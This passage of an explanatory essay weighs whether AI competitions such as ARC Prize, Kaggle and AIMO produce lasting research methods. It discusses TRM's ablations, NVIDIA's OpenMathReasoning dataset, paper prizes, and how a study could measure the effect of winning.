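s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output)

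If a is 1, the number keeps only the newest output. If a is 1/49, it moves about 2% of the way toward the newest output at each step and still retains about 54% of its old value after 30 steps. The model takes its answer only from the slower half of the list, so the faster numbers can hold intermediate work and a brief error is less likely to reach the answer. Removing all averaging lowered accuracy on the sudokus from 91.2% to 55.0%.

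This simpler model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 5.4 points above the published TRM result. Its 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 was half a point higher, a difference of less than one puzzle. Glass and colleagues also found a fault in TRM's maze training. A maze can have several equally short paths, and when the maze and its marked path were rotated together, the marked path could differ from the one the test expected. After they corrected this, TRM's best score averaged 94.5%, compared with the published 85.3%.

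TRM clearly meets the second condition among researchers. Glass and colleagues cite more than a dozen successors, and ARC Prize reports that NVARC's winning 2025 ensemble included parts based on TRM. But most of the successors are also tested on puzzles, and none of this evidence shows that TRM has been used in a practical product.

The third condition is harder to assess. Networks that reuse the same layers go back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2019, and HRM came from outside the contest. ARC supplied a well-known test, the ablation and a $50,000 award, which together brought a small model much more attention than its score alone would have.

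### Reuse of NVIDIA's mathematics data

A contest can also produce useful data. NVIDIA won the second round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) and released the problems and solutions from its entry as a dataset called OpenMathReasoning. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, used the dataset in the final stage of pretraining SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters. AIMO's 2026 proof contest allows entrants to build on the SmolLM family. NVIDIA has also used the problems to train its own later models, though this is weaker evidence that the data influenced work outside the company.

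The contest fairly clearly led to OpenMathReasoning, because the team assembled the dataset to win it. It is less clear how much the data improved SmolLM3, which Hugging Face also trained on many other sources. To find out, the company would have to train the model again without OpenMathReasoning. Reusing the dataset can also spread any mistakes in the answers that the team could not check.

### Remembered successes and redirected effort

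The famous cases are a biased sample. Kaggle has completed more than 5,000 contests, and few people could name a lasting method from more than a handful. If 20 of those contests had each produced a lasting method, the success rate would be about 0.4%. The true rate may be higher, because small improvements spread without anyone remembering where they came from, but a list of famous winners isn't enough to estimate it.

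Most of the successful methods also predate their contests, so researchers might have adopted them anyway. AlexNet's developers could have published the same result on ImageNet's photographs without a competition. But a contest can still speed up adoption, even if it produces no new ideas. Sceptics of neural networks could less easily dismiss AlexNet's result as a weak comparison, because rival teams had done their best on the same hidden images.

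A prize may also draw researchers away from better work. ARC Prize heard in 2024 that several large corporate laboratories had started internal efforts on its puzzles. The number of entries does not show whether such efforts advance research. If the researchers mainly learned how to generate more ARC puzzles, the diversion could do more harm than good, but if they improved test-time training, the narrow task was a convenient place to do general research.

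### Paying for ideas as well as scores

ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by also awarding prizes for papers. In 2025, TRM won the first paper prize, which was worth twice the first prize for scores, although its result on ARC-AGI-2 would have earned only about $5,000 in the scored ranking. The second paper prize, worth $20,000, went to SOAR, a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles and trains a language model on its own attempts.

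For 2026, ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* offers $450,000, of which $75,000 is guaranteed to the top three papers. The rest is for papers that score above 4.5 out of 5. Each paper needs a working contest entry, but the entry doesn't need a high score. Judges give equal weight to six qualities:

- accuracy on the leaderboard
- usefulness beyond the competition
- progress towards 85% on the puzzles
- an explanation of why the method works
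- completeness
- novelty

A good leaderboard score still matters for the larger pool. If the 4.5 is an average, a paper needs more than 27 of the 30 available points, so even with full marks for everything else it would need more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. An original idea that barely works so far could win one of the three guaranteed prizes, but not a share of the $375,000.

Paper prizes reward research contributions more directly than prizes for high scores do, but judges have only a few weeks to guess which ideas will last. A sponsor could hold back part of the money for three years, then award it to the method outsiders found most useful.

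### How to measure the effect

A study of how winning methods influence later research should begin with a complete list of contests, including forgotten ones, and follow the published methods for perhaps five years. Researchers could count a method as adopted when at least two unconnected groups had used it on a different task. They would also need ablations. Otherwise, when counting successors to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), they could credit the hierarchy for gains that came from repeated correction.

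Close finishes offer a natural experiment. When luck decides between first and second place, the two methods should be about equally good on average, so a difference in later adoption would measure the effect of winning. If outsiders adopted 10% of winning methods and 5% of second-place methods, researchers would need about 430 close contests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaggle's archive may contain that many.

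That comparison would miss any benefit the contest gives to all its entrants. To measure the effect of holding a contest at all, a conference such as NeurIPS could choose by lottery among proposals that its reviewers rated about equally, then compare later progress on the accepted and rejected topics. Even if all 16 competitions a year were chosen by lottery, reaching 430 competitions would take about 27 years. A faster study would need several conferences to take part, or a measure of progress that detects smaller changes than the adoption of a whole method.
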